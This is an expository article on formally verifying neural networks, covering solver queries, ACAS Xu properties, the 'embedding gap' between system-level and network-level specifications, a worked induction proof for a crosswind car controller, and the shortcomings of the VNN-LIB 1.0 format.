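# Specifying and verifying properties of neural networks: specification languages and the embedding gap

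## Neural networks, formal properties and the tools that check them

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove that a trained neural network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated range. Testing cannot do this because it runs the network on only a finite list of inputs. The field began with two concerns. Engineers wanted to use networks as controllers, for instance in collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft, where one wrong output in a rare situation can cause a crash. Machine-learning researchers also found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could flip the answer of a very accurate network. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, count more than a dozen automatic verification tools, including Marabou, αβ-CROWN and PyRAT. An annual competition has compared such tools since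 2020.

Such a tool is called a solver, or by some authors a "neural network verifier". Solvers accept only inequalities over unlabelled numbers, whereas the person who needs the guarantee thinks in metres, drug doses or words. The lack of a practical method for linking the two is called the "embedding gap". Specification languages, which are small programming languages for stating properties, are meant to provide that link.

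### A network as a function

A trained network is a function f: ℝᵐ → ℝⁿ, which takes m real numbers and returns n real numbers. Layers of nodes compute the output from the input. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by constants called weights, adds up the results and another constant called a bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases. The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, a), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

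*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts from about the smallest network possible, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). At x = 3 the output is 7. At x = −3, 2x + 1 is −5, so the ReLU returns 0. The graph is flat up to x = −0.5 and then rises in a straight line. Larger ReLU networks also divide their input space, which has more dimensions, into regions and are linear within each one.

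*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) started the present line of solvers. The paper uses a network with one input x, two ReLUs h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and output y = h₁ + h₂.

| x | h₁ | h₂ | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

So y is the absolute value of x. (The paper describes the output as always identical to the input. With the equations it gives, that is true only when x is not negative, which happens to cover the one query it works through.)

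### The verification problem and its negation

Properties of networks mostly have one shape:

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

The precondition P picks out the inputs of interest, and the postcondition Q is what the output must satisfy. A quantifier is a phrase that fixes how much of a range a statement covers. The two common ones are "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃).

The range usually holds infinitely many inputs, so no one can check them one at a time. A solver therefore works on the negation:

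there exists x: P(x) and not Q(f(x))

An x of this kind is a counterexample. Proving that none exists is equivalent to proving the original property, because a formula holds under every assignment of values exactly when no assignment satisfies its negation. A claim about infinitely many inputs therefore becomes a search for a single one, and anyone can confirm a reported counterexample by running the network on it.

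A query asks a solver whether there is an input that satisfies all the given constraints. The query is satisfiable (SAT) if there is one and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) if there is none. Newcomers tend to mix up what the two results mean for the property being checked. When the query encodes the negation of a property, UNSAT means that the property holds, and SAT comes with an input that violates it.

For the earlier two-ReLU network, the query of Katz and colleagues is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 with 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1, which is satisfiable, for instance by x = 0.5. To prove that y stays below 1.5 whenever x lies between −1 and 1, we can use the query −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 with y ≥ 1.5. This query is unsatisfiable, so the property holds.

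A less artificial case comes from Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a cross-wind pushes it sideways. A network receives the current and the previous reading of a noisy position sensor, c and p, both in metres from the centre line, and returns a change v in the car's sideways velocity. Here m = 2 and n = 1. Leaving aside how the program rescales the readings for the network, the controller has to satisfy

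for all c, p: |c| ≤ 3.25 and |p| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ |v + 2c − p| < 1.25

For example, if both readings are 1 metre, v must lie between −2.25 and 0.25, so the controller may push the car back towards the centre but only slightly further out. A counterexample is a pair of readings within 3.25 metres for which v + 2c − p is at least 1.25 or at most −1.25.

### How a solver decides

*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) starts from the observation that a network, apart from its activation functions, is a system of linear equations. Linear programming, a standard method, solves such systems quickly. It cannot handle ReLUs directly, because each ReLU allows two cases. Either its input is at least 0 and the output equals the input, or its input is at most 0 and the output is 0. The direct solution is to solve one linear problem for each combination of cases, but a network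 with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations.

Bounds reduce the solver's work. In the query with y ≥ 1.5, x lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. That range includes 1.5, so these bounds alone don't settle the query. The solver then splits on the first ReLU. If x ≥ 0, then −x is at most 0, h₂ is 0, and y is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1. Both cases contradict y ≥ 1.5, so the solver can answer "unsatisfiable" after one split, without checking all four combinations of the two ReLUs.

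Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues, delays splitting even longer. It lets a ReLU's input and output be inconsistent for a while, adjusts their values to repair the inconsistency, and splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues ran it on 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype of an aircraft system called ACAS Xu. Each network has 2^300 combinations of ReLU states, but once the solver had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined the states of the rest.

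Albarghouthi calls this family of methods constraint-based, or complete, and contrasts it with approximate, abstraction-based methods, which push a whole set of inputs through the layers and look only at the resulting bounds. On the small network, intervals alone prove that y stays below 2.5 but can't prove that it stays below 1.5, although both are true. A complete method would eventually prove the tighter bound, but such proofs may take a long time. Reluplex timed out on 4 of the 45 networks for one of the properties that Katz and colleagues tried.

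### Why the problem is hard, and what solvers will accept

The verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. That puts it among the hardest of the problems whose positive answers a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows an algorithm for any of these whose running time stays manageable in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argued for this by turning a famous NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT is the question whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a list true, where a clause is an "or" of three terms. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

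1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

is 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. One ReLU has computed one clause. Add the clauses up and the query is whether the sum can reach the number of clauses, so a fast solver for networks would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of that argument. The part of the construction meant to keep each real-valued input near 0 or 1 also allows 0.5. The claim that one can quickly check a guessed input set no limit on how many digits the input might need. They repaired both halves, so the result stands, and showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for a network with one hidden layer and one output. It becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays under a fixed limit, however many inputs there are, because the difficulty lies in guessing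 which ReLUs are active. After that, only a linear program remains.

Linear constraints are preferred for a similar reason. Deciding whether a formula made of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not" can be satisfied is NP-complete, but Albarghouthi notes that solvers for this problem do well on large formulas. If the formulas can include polynomials, the best known algorithms take doubly exponential time in the worst case. With functions like exp and cos, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance.

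Most solvers also require a property to use a single kind of quantifier. A solver searches for one assignment to all the variables at once, which amounts to a single "there exists". It can check a property whose only quantifier is "for all", because the negation has exactly this form. This method doesn't work for "for every position of the car there exists a steering correction that brings it back". The negation is that some position exists for which all corrections fail, and the "all" remains after the solver has picked the position.

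### Proof assistants and types

A proof assistant, also called an interactive theorem prover, is a program that checks every step of a proof its user writes. Examples include Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Proof assistants accept far more mathematics than solvers do, but the user has to come up with much of the argument.

The car example shows why one might want both a proof assistant and a specialised solver. Daggitt and colleagues prove in Agda that the car never leaves the road on a journey of any length, by induction on the sequence of wind changes and sensor errors. A solver query about one call of the controller cannot express that claim. But solvers can handle much larger networks. Daggitt and colleagues report that the largest network verified purely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, compared with up to millions for specialised solvers. These counts are only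 a rough guide, since difficulty depends on the property as much as on the size. On one ACAS Xu network, Reluplex took 6 seconds to answer a question about a tiny region of inputs and four hours to answer the same question about a region ten times as wide.

Some specification languages borrow dependent types from proof assistants to catch errors in the shapes of tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers with a definite shape, such as a list of five measurements or a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. A type is a label that a programming language attaches to an expression to record what sort of value it stands for, so that a checker can reject, say, the sum of a number and a word before the program runs. Ordinary types often record only that a value is a tensor. A dependent type can mention values, so it can also record the shape, as in "tensor of rational numbers of shape 28 by 28". The checker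 then catches errors such as passing a 28 by 27 image to the network or reading an eleventh score from a network with ten outputs. VNN-LIB, the common text format for queries, has no types that a user can write.

Dependent types can also express theorems. In a language like Agda, a theorem is written as a type and its proof as an expression of that type, so type-checking the expression checks the proof.

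### Three kinds of property

Cordeiro and colleagues sort the properties that people verify into geometric properties, hyper-properties and domain-specific ones.

Geometric properties refer to distances around known data and ignore what the numbers mean. The standard example is local robustness. Fix an input x̂, perhaps an image from the training set, and require that

for all x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

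where the double bars measure distance and ε and δ are small constants. For a classifier the usual postcondition is that x gets the same label as x̂. If distance means the largest change in any one coordinate, the precondition is just a lower and an upper limit on each input, which suits a solver well. Katz and colleagues tried five points and five radii on one ACAS Xu network. Around the first point the label was stable at radius 0.025, and at 0.05 the solver found an input that changed it. The guarantee is modest. It covers the neighbourhoods that someone chose to check, and if the network mislabels x̂, local robustness means that it mislabels the neighbours too.

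Hyper-properties must hold for any inputs, and the usual examples compare several runs of the network. Global robustness drops the fixed point x̂ and requires that any two inputs close to each other give similar outputs. Cordeiro and colleagues also list monotonicity here:

for all x, x′: x > x′ ⇒ f(x) ≥ f(x′)

A model of house prices should not predict a lower price when floor area increases and everything else about the house stays the same. A counterexample to this monotonicity property, or to global robustness, is a pair of inputs, so the query needs two copies of the network and twice as many ReLUs. The query is also no longer confined to the small input region that makes local robustness manageable. Katz and colleagues managed to prove global robustness only on small networks.

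Domain-specific properties depend on what the inputs and outputs stand for, and ACAS Xu is the oldest benchmark for them. The system advises an unmanned aircraft, the "ownship", on how to avoid another aircraft, the "intruder". Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then explored replacing the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five measurements and returns a score for each of five options: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

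Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and coming closer. Katz and colleagues give its precondition as follows:

| Measurement | Constraint |
| --- | --- |
| distance to the intruder (feet) | between 1500 and 1800 |
| angle to the intruder (radians) | between −0.06 and 0.06 |
| heading of the intruder relative to the ownship (radians) | at least 3.10 |
| speed of the ownship (feet per second) | at least 980 |
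| speed of the intruder (feet per second) | at least 960 |

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Its negation is that the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. This gives four linear inequalities, which a solver can take directly. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 applicable networks in just under eight hours of total computing time.

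### Why the logic of ordinary programs does not carry over

Albarghouthi traces the practice of proving programs correct to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short routine computes factorials. Turing split the program into single instructions, proved a small lemma about each, and combined the lemmas. Preconditions and postconditions come from the same tradition and transfer easily to networks, but this way of splitting up a proof does not. A programmer can state what a loop or subroutine is for and prove that fact separately, whereas no one can state what the seventeenth node of the third layer is for, so there is no lemma to prove about it. Daggitt and colleagues give this as one of two reasons why proof assistants, whose strength is modular reasoning, are poorly suited to networks. The other is the size of the networks. Solvers do not need lemmas because they treat the network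 as one large block of arithmetic.

The other obstacle is that many tasks have no definition of the right answer. Turing could compare his routine with the mathematical factorial, but nobody has a formula for which images contain a cat or which Hindi sentence correctly translates an English one, which is why people train networks for such tasks. Verifiers can only state partial requirements and hope they have picked the important ones.

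Even with experts at hand, a specification can be wrong. The ACAS Xu networks had a lookup table as a reference, and checking one property did expose an input on which a network disagreed with the table, a fault that retraining was meant to fix. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested. This was because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which is acceptable at that distance, so the property was wrong. Albarghouthi is among those who think that specification is harder than verification.

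## From a system requirement to a network property: the embedding gap

The system requirement is that the car stays on the road. To verify this using the inequality |v + 2c − p| < 1.25, someone has to show that the inequality is enough to keep the car on the road, and restate it for the network, whose inputs are rescaled numbers rather than metres. Daggitt and colleagues divide this work into three lemmas. Good tools exist for the first and last, but not for the middle one.

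### Three properties and three lemmas

A program can be complete except for one function, H, that nobody knows how to write down, such as the one from two sensor readings to a good steering correction. H takes objects from a problem space and returns objects in a result space. Both spaces contain things people can interpret, such as distances, images or text, and some of these may be discrete, like the position of a switch. We write s(h) for the program with some function h in place of the missing one.

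The trained network f can replace H only if its inputs and outputs are converted. The embedding function e turns an object from the problem space into m numbers, and the unembedding function u turns the network's n output numbers into a result. The composition u∘f∘e (apply e, then f, then u) therefore replaces H, and the finished program is s(u∘f∘e). Cordeiro and colleagues give rescaling inputs and resizing images as typical conversions.

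There are now three things one can state a property about:

| Property | Subject | Language | In the car example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| system property Ψ | the program s(u∘f∘e) | the surroundings of the system | the car never leaves the road |
| solution property Φ | the wrapped network u∘f∘e | problem space | the inequality, in metres |
| network property Ξ | the bare network f | embedding space | the inequality after rescaling |

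The lemmas connect them:

1. for all h: Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h))
2. for all g: Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u∘g∘e)
3. Ξ(f)

The final result follows from applying the lemmas in reverse order. Lemma 3 gives Ξ(f). Lemma 2, with g = f, then gives Φ(u∘f∘e), and Lemma 1, with h = u∘f∘e, gives Ψ(s(u∘f∘e)). Only Lemma 3 is about the trained network, so retraining requires redoing only that proof, as long as the conversions stay the same.

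Some tools, such as CORA and JuliaReach, avoid the decomposition by computing which states the network and its surroundings can reach together. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) object that such guarantees usually cover only a limited period. A result about the first hundred steps, for example, doesn't show that the car never leaves the road. They also object that the tools slow down quickly as the period or the system grows.

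(Readers who go on to that paper should know that its letters differ. There Φ is the system property, ψ is the specification of the network, and two lemmas take the place of three. Its car network reads metres directly, so e and u do nothing, Φ and Ξ coincide, and the middle lemma is trivial.)

### Which tool can prove which lemma

Lemma 1 replaces the network with the assumption that it satisfies Φ, which leaves only ordinary code and a model of the surroundings to reason about. Proof assistants are good at this kind of reasoning. Finding Φ usually takes deep knowledge of the problem domain, but Daggitt and colleagues see no need for a new method, since the verification community has decades of practice in splitting up proofs about ordinary systems. In practice, one tries to prove Ψ and works downwards until the proof depends on a fact that only the controller can provide, and uses that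 fact as Φ.

Lemma 3 is better suited to solvers, which can handle up to millions of neurons, than to proof assistants, which can handle a few hundred. In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues cited recent proofs about networks of 10 or 20 nodes in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. In 2026, Daggitt and colleagues also reported that attempts in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra all ran into slow type checking and verification. These attempts supported only 3 kinds of operation, whereas the format of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, has 3500.

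The car's controller has over 20,000 nodes, which Daggitt and colleagues call "complete overkill" for the task. They can use a network of that size because the proof assistant stores only the statement that a function called "controller" satisfies Φ, not the network itself.

Neither kind of tool suits Lemma 2. A solver takes a network and some linear inequalities as input. Lemma 2 involves e and u, which may be arbitrary code with loops, conditionals and table lookups, as well as problem-space objects, which may be discrete. It also covers every network g, while a solver analyses the particular networks it is given.

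A proof assistant can express all of this, but then a person has to write out Ξ and reason about it. The variables in Ξ have no units or meanings, and their number grows with the input. Limits on the pixels of a 28 by 28 image already take 1,568 inequalities, two for each pixel, and real networks may have tens of thousands of inputs. In a talk, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, put the objection in terms of the user: people who don't even want to write Ξ down "definitely don't want to have to directly reason about it". (The corresponding passage of the Vehicle paper prints Φ where it must mean Ξ, since Φ is the readable one.)

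The embedding gap lies in Lemma 2, for which there is no general method, though a small example can be worked out by hand. The car's embedding function maps a position of x metres, between −4 and 4, to (x + 4)/8, which lies between 0 and 1, and u leaves the output unchanged. The limit of 3.25 metres on a sensor reading therefore becomes 0.90625.

Even here mistakes are easy to make and hard to see. Suppose the person writing the solver's input limits by hand wrongly believes that e covers positions from −5 to 5 metres. They will convert 3.25 to 0.825, which stands for 2.6 metres in the real program. It is hard to tell by looking at 0.825 that it should be 0.90625, and the solver could answer "unsatisfiable" even though the query left out a car 3 metres from the centre.

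By default, people currently write the specification three times, once each for the training software, the solver and the proof assistant, and then judge informally that the three versions agree. Daggitt and colleagues conclude that a tool should derive Ξ from Φ, e and u. The user would write those in metres, so that an engineer who knows nothing about machine learning could check them, and a compiler would produce the rest.

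### A yes/no question as a number

Rescaling a distance does little harm, because every number between 0 and 1 still stands for some position. With discrete data most numbers stand for nothing. Cordeiro and colleagues take an input with two possible values, "yes" and "no", which the embedding function codes as 0 and 1. The exact constraint for the solver is

x = 0 or x = 1

Each "or" gives the solver more cases to consider. Twenty such inputs already allow 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million, before the solver has looked at a single ReLU. The usual way out is to replace the constraint by

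0 ≤ x ≤ 1

This has no "or" in it and is much cheaper. It also admits values like 0.005 and 0.97, which correspond to no answer.

A small network shows what can go wrong. Let

y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x)

and require that y is at least 0.5 whichever answer the user gives. At x = 0 and at x = 1 the output is 1, so the network meets the requirement. The relaxed query asks for an x between 0 and 1 with y below 0.5, and x = 0.5 gives y = 0. The solver correctly reports "satisfiable", but its counterexample is a user who answered halfway between yes and no.

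For a "for all" property, this error is safe, because a proof for the whole interval also covers both ends. In terms of the lemmas, the relaxed Ξ still implies Φ but is stronger than necessary. This can cause false alarms, and possibly a round of retraining to repair a fault that no user could trigger. For a "there exists" property, the error is dangerous, because the solver may return 0.97 as evidence that a suitable answer exists. The solver cannot detect the error, since the query contains only a variable x and its limits. The information that x was a yes/no question is in e, which the person who wrote the query by hand left out.

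### Deriving the controller property of the car

*Exporting to Agda*, a chapter of the tutorial for the Vehicle specification language, introduces the controller property with the words "it turns out". The derivation is short and shows where each number comes from.

The example goes back to Boyer, Green and Moore (1990), in *The use of a formal simulator to verify a simple real time control program*, who proved that a small conventional program keeps a vehicle within three units of its course in a variable crosswind. Daggitt and colleagues adapted the problem to a neural controller with a noisy sensor. Their model moves in discrete steps, and its state consists of four numbers:

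- w, the wind speed, as the distance by which the wind pushes the car sideways in one step
- p, the position of the car, in metres from the centre line
- v, the car's own sideways velocity, in metres per step
- r, the latest sensor reading

In each step the wind shifts by some amount d and the sensor makes some error ε′. With primes for the new values, and h for the controller as the program sees it (that is, u∘f∘e), the step is

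w′ = w + d

p′ = p + v + w′

r′ = p′ + ε′

v′ = v + h(r′, r)

All four numbers start at 0. The wind shifts by at most 1 per step, so |d| ≤ 1, and the sensor is off by at most 0.25, so |ε′| ≤ 0.25. Neither the wind speed nor the car's velocity has a limit. The road is 6 metres wide, so Ψ requires |p| ≤ 3 after any number of steps. Without steering, if the wind shifts by 1 three times in a row, the car's positions are 1, 3 and 6, so it leaves the road on the third step.

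The natural method is induction, which requires a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Not every step preserves |p| ≤ 3, because a car can be on the road and already moving off it. If p = 3 and v + w = 2, the next position is at least 4, whatever the wind does. The induction hypothesis therefore has to constrain the car's motion as well as its position.

The useful quantity is p + v + w, which is the next position if the wind stays the same. The wind can shift that position by up to 1 metre, so the sum must stay at least 1 metre away from the edges of the road. The hypothesis is therefore

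|p + v + w| < 2

together with two facts about the last reading, |r| ≤ 3.25 and |r − p| ≤ 0.25. All of this is true at the start, where everything is 0.

After one step, the new position is p′ = (p + v + w) + d, so |p′| < 2 + 1 = 3 and the car is on the road. The new reading is off by at most 0.25, so |r′| < 3.25. The controller therefore only receives readings within 3.25 metres, which explains the precondition of Φ.

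It remains to restore the bound on the sum. The new sum is

p′ + v′ + w′ = p′ + v + h(r′, r) + w′

From the equation for the position, v + w′ = p′ − p. Substituting this removes the wind and the velocity, neither of which the controller can observe:

p′ + v′ + w′ = h(r′, r) + 2p′ − p

The controller doesn't know p′ and p either, only the readings. Write ε for the error in the previous reading, so that p′ = r′ − ε′ and p = r − ε. Then

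p′ + v′ + w′ = (h(r′, r) + 2r′ − r) − 2ε′ + ε

The error terms add up to at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. To keep the whole expression below 2 in size, it's enough that

|h(r′, r) + 2r′ − r| < 1.25

and this, for all readings within 3.25 metres, is the solution property Φ. It is the inequality from the first section, where c and p stood for the current and the previous reading and v for the output of the controller.

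The bound of 1.25 is half the road's width minus one wind shift and three sensor errors (3 − 1 − 3 × 0.25). If the last two readings were r and r′, the car seems to have moved by r′ − r. If it moves by the same amount again, it will be at r′ + (r′ − r) = 2r′ − r. Φ requires this forecast plus the controller's correction h to be within 1.25 metres of the centre line.

The simplest controller that satisfies Φ aims the forecast exactly at the centre: h(r′, r) = r − 2r′. Here are its first three steps with wind and sensor both working against it:

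| Step | d | ε′ | w | p | r | h | v | p + v + w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.25 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.75 | 4.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.75 | 2 | −5.75 | −3.5 | −0.75 |

With this controller, only the sensor errors remain in the sum. The sum never exceeds 0.75 in absolute value, so the car always stays within 1.75 metres of the centre.

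The published Agda proof has the same overall structure. Daggitt and colleagues state the theorem for every finite list of valid observations, where an observation is a wind shift and a sensor error, and prove that the car is on the road in the final state. Every shorter journey is also such a list, so the theorem covers every step along the way. They describe the proof as an induction with "a suitable inductive hypothesis", leave the details to the accompanying code, and print the one fact about the controller that the inductive step requires. This fact matches the inequality derived above, including the readings of up to 3.25 metres and the strict bound of 1.25. A bound of "at most 1.25" would also work, because the same argument keeps the sum at 2 or less and the position at 3 or less, which is all the theorem requires.

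Imandra's documentation reproduces the 1990 proof for the original problem, with whole-number positions, an exact sensor and a fixed controller. Its induction hypothesis lists 13 "good" combinations of p and v + w. In all 13, p + v + w lies between −2 and 2, the same limits as above. Thirty-five whole-number combinations with |p| ≤ 3 meet those limits, but a proof about one known controller can use fewer. Lemma 1 has to hold for every controller that satisfies Φ, so its hypothesis must cover whatever such a controller might do.

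### Recognising a badly chosen solution property

Lemma 1 is false if the solution property is too weak. For example, forgetting the sensor errors in the last step would give the condition |h(r′, r) + 2r′ − r| < 2, which the controller h(r′, r) = r − 2r′ + 1.9 satisfies. If the wind shifts by 1 in the first step while the sensor reads 0.25 too low, the car is at 1, the reading is 0.75 and the correction is 0.4. If the wind then shifts by 1 again, the next position is 1 + 0.4 + 2 = 3.4, which is off the road.

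The property should also cover readings beyond 3 metres, even though the road ends there. A car at 2.9 metres can produce a reading of 3.15, and a property limited to readings of up to 3 metres would not restrict the controller for that reading.

In the proof assistant, both mistakes lead to an inductive step that cannot be proved. A poorly chosen induction hypothesis, such as |p| ≤ 3, can also cause this. To distinguish these mistakes from a bad hypothesis, one can look for a controller that satisfies Φ but violates Ψ, like the one with 1.9. If such a controller exists, changing the hypothesis will not make the proof succeed.

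Whether Φ is too weak also depends on Ψ. Boyer, Green and Moore proved a second theorem, that the vehicle returns to its course if the wind stays steady for at least four steps. The car's Φ does not guarantee this. For example, the controller h(r′, r) = r − 2r′ + 1.2 satisfies Φ, but in a steady wind with an exact sensor the car will drive 1.2 metres off centre indefinitely.

The opposite mistake is to write a Φ that no network can satisfy. Proving Lemma 1 doesn't reveal this mistake, because if no function satisfies Φ, then "for all h: Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h))" is vacuously true and the proof assistant will accept it. For example, with a sensor error of up to 0.7 metres, the bound in Φ becomes 3 − 1 − 2.1 = −0.1. No absolute value is below that, yet the algebra of the induction still works. A simple precaution is to write down one function that satisfies Φ, such as r − 2r′ for the car, before training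 anything.

A network may still be unable to compute such a function. ReLU networks are continuous, so their output cannot jump. The 1990 controller uses only the signs of two successive positions, and its output jumps as the vehicle crosses the centre line. If Φ required the network to agree with that controller at every real-valued position, training would never succeed, even though the controller is safe in its own whole-number model.

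More often, Φ can be met but is stronger than the system needs. Lemma 1 shows that Φ is enough for Ψ, but Ψ may hold without it. For example, a controller that returns r − 2r′ when both readings are within 2 metres, and otherwise does nothing, violates Φ on some readings, such as when both are 3. But such readings never occur, because this controller keeps the car's positions within 1.75 metres and the readings within 2. A solver's counterexample to the network property therefore does not prove that the car can leave the road.

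When the counterexamples all lie near the edge of the road, changing Φ may be easier than continuing to retrain. The derivation works for any bound b up to 1.25, as long as Φ covers readings up to b + 2 metres. With b = 0.5, the controller has to aim more accurately, but only for readings up to 2.5 metres. Neither version implies the other, and either one is enough to prove the theorem.

A tighter bound also has a drawback, because it gives the network less freedom. Daggitt and colleagues point out that a real car also has to reach way points and avoid obstacles, and they would like the safety property to leave room for such goals. The bound of 1.25 allows the network's forecast to fall within a band 2.5 metres wide, while b = 0.5 narrows the band to 1 metre.

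## Writing the property in the solvers' own format

Without a higher-level language, an engineer has to write the network property Ξ by hand in VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 of this format is a subset of SMT-LIB, the input language of general-purpose solvers for logical formulas. Each expression goes in brackets with the operator first, so a ≤ b becomes `(<= a b)`. A query is a list of assertions, and the solver searches for an input that makes all of them true. The network is stored in a separate ONNX file. Variables beginning with X stand for its inputs, and variables beginning with Y stand for its outputs.

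### The car's property in version 1.0

The car's controller has to satisfy |v + 2c − p| < 1.25 for readings of up to 3.25 metres. The embedding function maps x metres to (x + 4)/8, so c = 8·X0 − 4 and p = 8·X1 − 4, while the output Y0 is v itself. Substituting gives

v + 2c − p = Y0 + 16·X0 − 8·X1 − 4

The network must therefore keep Y0 + 16·X0 − 8·X1 strictly between 2.75 and 5.25. The query describes a violation:

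```
; input bounds
(assert (>= X0 0.09375))
(assert (<= X0 0.90625))
(assert (>= X1 0.09375))
(assert (<= X1 0.90625))

; the forecast misses the centre by 1.25 metres or more
(assert (or
  (>= (+ Y0 (* 16.0 X0) (* -8.0 X1)) 5.25)
  (<= (+ Y0 (* 16.0 X0) (* -8.0 X1)) 2.75)))
```

The numbers 0.09375 and 0.90625 stand for −3.25 and 3.25 metres.

VNN-LIB supports only satisfaction queries, so, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, the writer has to negate every "for all" property by hand. Here that means turning two strict inequalities joined by "and" into two non-strict ones joined by "or". An engineer could easily write the last two inequalities as separate assertions instead. The solver would then answer "unsatisfiable" for every network, because no number is both at least 5.25 and at most 2.75, and the engineer would mistake that answer for a proof.

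### One image, 1,568 bounds

Local robustness takes one line of mathematics, but in VNN-LIB a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels needs 1,568 bounds. If pixel 300 has brightness 0.5 and ε is 0.01, its two bounds are

```
(assert (>= X300 0.49))
(assert (<= X300 0.51))
```

Suppose the network sorts images into ten classes and the correct one is class 7. A counterexample is an image for which some other class scores at least as high, so the query also needs an "or" of nine comparisons, from `(>= Y0 Y7)` to `(>= Y9 Y7)`. The file doesn't contain the symbol ε, so the writer has to generate the bounds again to try ε = 0.02.

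Cordeiro and colleagues say such a file is "a couple of thousand lines" long. Their caption gives the network 792 inputs, although they later describe the same images as 28 by 28, which is 784 pixels. The snippet may come from a benchmark listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). That benchmark's network has 792 inputs because it reads a description of a distortion along with the image. The same competition includes an image classifier with 150,528 inputs, and a query that lets every pixel vary needs 301,056 bounds.

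### What version 1.0 leaves undefined

Length is only an inconvenience, and a script can write the bounds. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, describe more serious faults.

Version 1.0 has no formal syntax, so solver developers wrote their own parsers, which accept incompatible variants of the format. For example, the Python package *vnnlib* is designed to accept all the syntax that an example parser from the competition accepts, plus some extra. A file that uses the extra syntax may load in one tool and fail in another.

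The car's query shows the problem too, because its last assertion adds inputs to an output. Roy and colleagues describe version 2.0 as having the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0, which would make the assertion legal. Ladner and colleagues say version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints, and without a grammar nobody can settle the question. The proposers of LinearizeNN, a competition benchmark about steering a taxiing aircraft, ran into this limit in practice because their property compares the network's output with a linear function of its input. They added a connection that copies the inputs to the output, followed by a layer that computes the linear function. The same method works for the car. The altered network returns t = Y0 + 16·X0 − 8·X1, and the query only has to compare t with 2.75 and 5.25.

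A version 1.0 query also covers only one network, with one input tensor and one output tensor. This rules out monotonicity and any property that relates two different networks. People have worked around this by merging the models into one ONNX file. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, one network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance and another estimates the distance from the picture, so the proposers joined the two. Roy and colleagues object that the solver can't detect when two parts of a merged network are copies, so it can't reuse bounds from one in the other. They also object that the finished system will run separate files rather than the merged one.

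Version 1.0 has no numeric types either. Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, while many solvers treat them as functions on exact real numbers. The author of a query cannot specify which arithmetic the answer should apply to. Rounding also complicated the competition's checks on counterexamples, and earlier editions allowed for it by accepting small violations of the constraints. For example, the two-ReLU network that computes |x|, with x between −1 and 1, has no input that satisfies the query y ≥ 1.00005, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 the input x = 1 would pass as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to meet their constraints exactly. A counterexample whose outputs needed the tolerance still earned full points, but could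 no longer be used to penalise a solver that had answered "unsatisfiable".

Finally, version 1.0 has no formal semantics, that is, no precise rule for turning a query into a mathematical problem. Without such a rule, nobody can prove that a solver is solving the right problem, or that a compiler generating queries preserves the meaning of its source.

ONNX has the same gap. Its documentation explained the convolution operator, a building block of image networks, in one sentence: it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". In mathematics, convolution reverses the filter before multiplying, but machine-learning libraries usually don't reverse it. For the input (1, 2) and the filter (1, 0), the result is 2 with the reversal and 1 without it, and the documentation's sentence is consistent with both. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the descriptions of other operators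 refer readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details.

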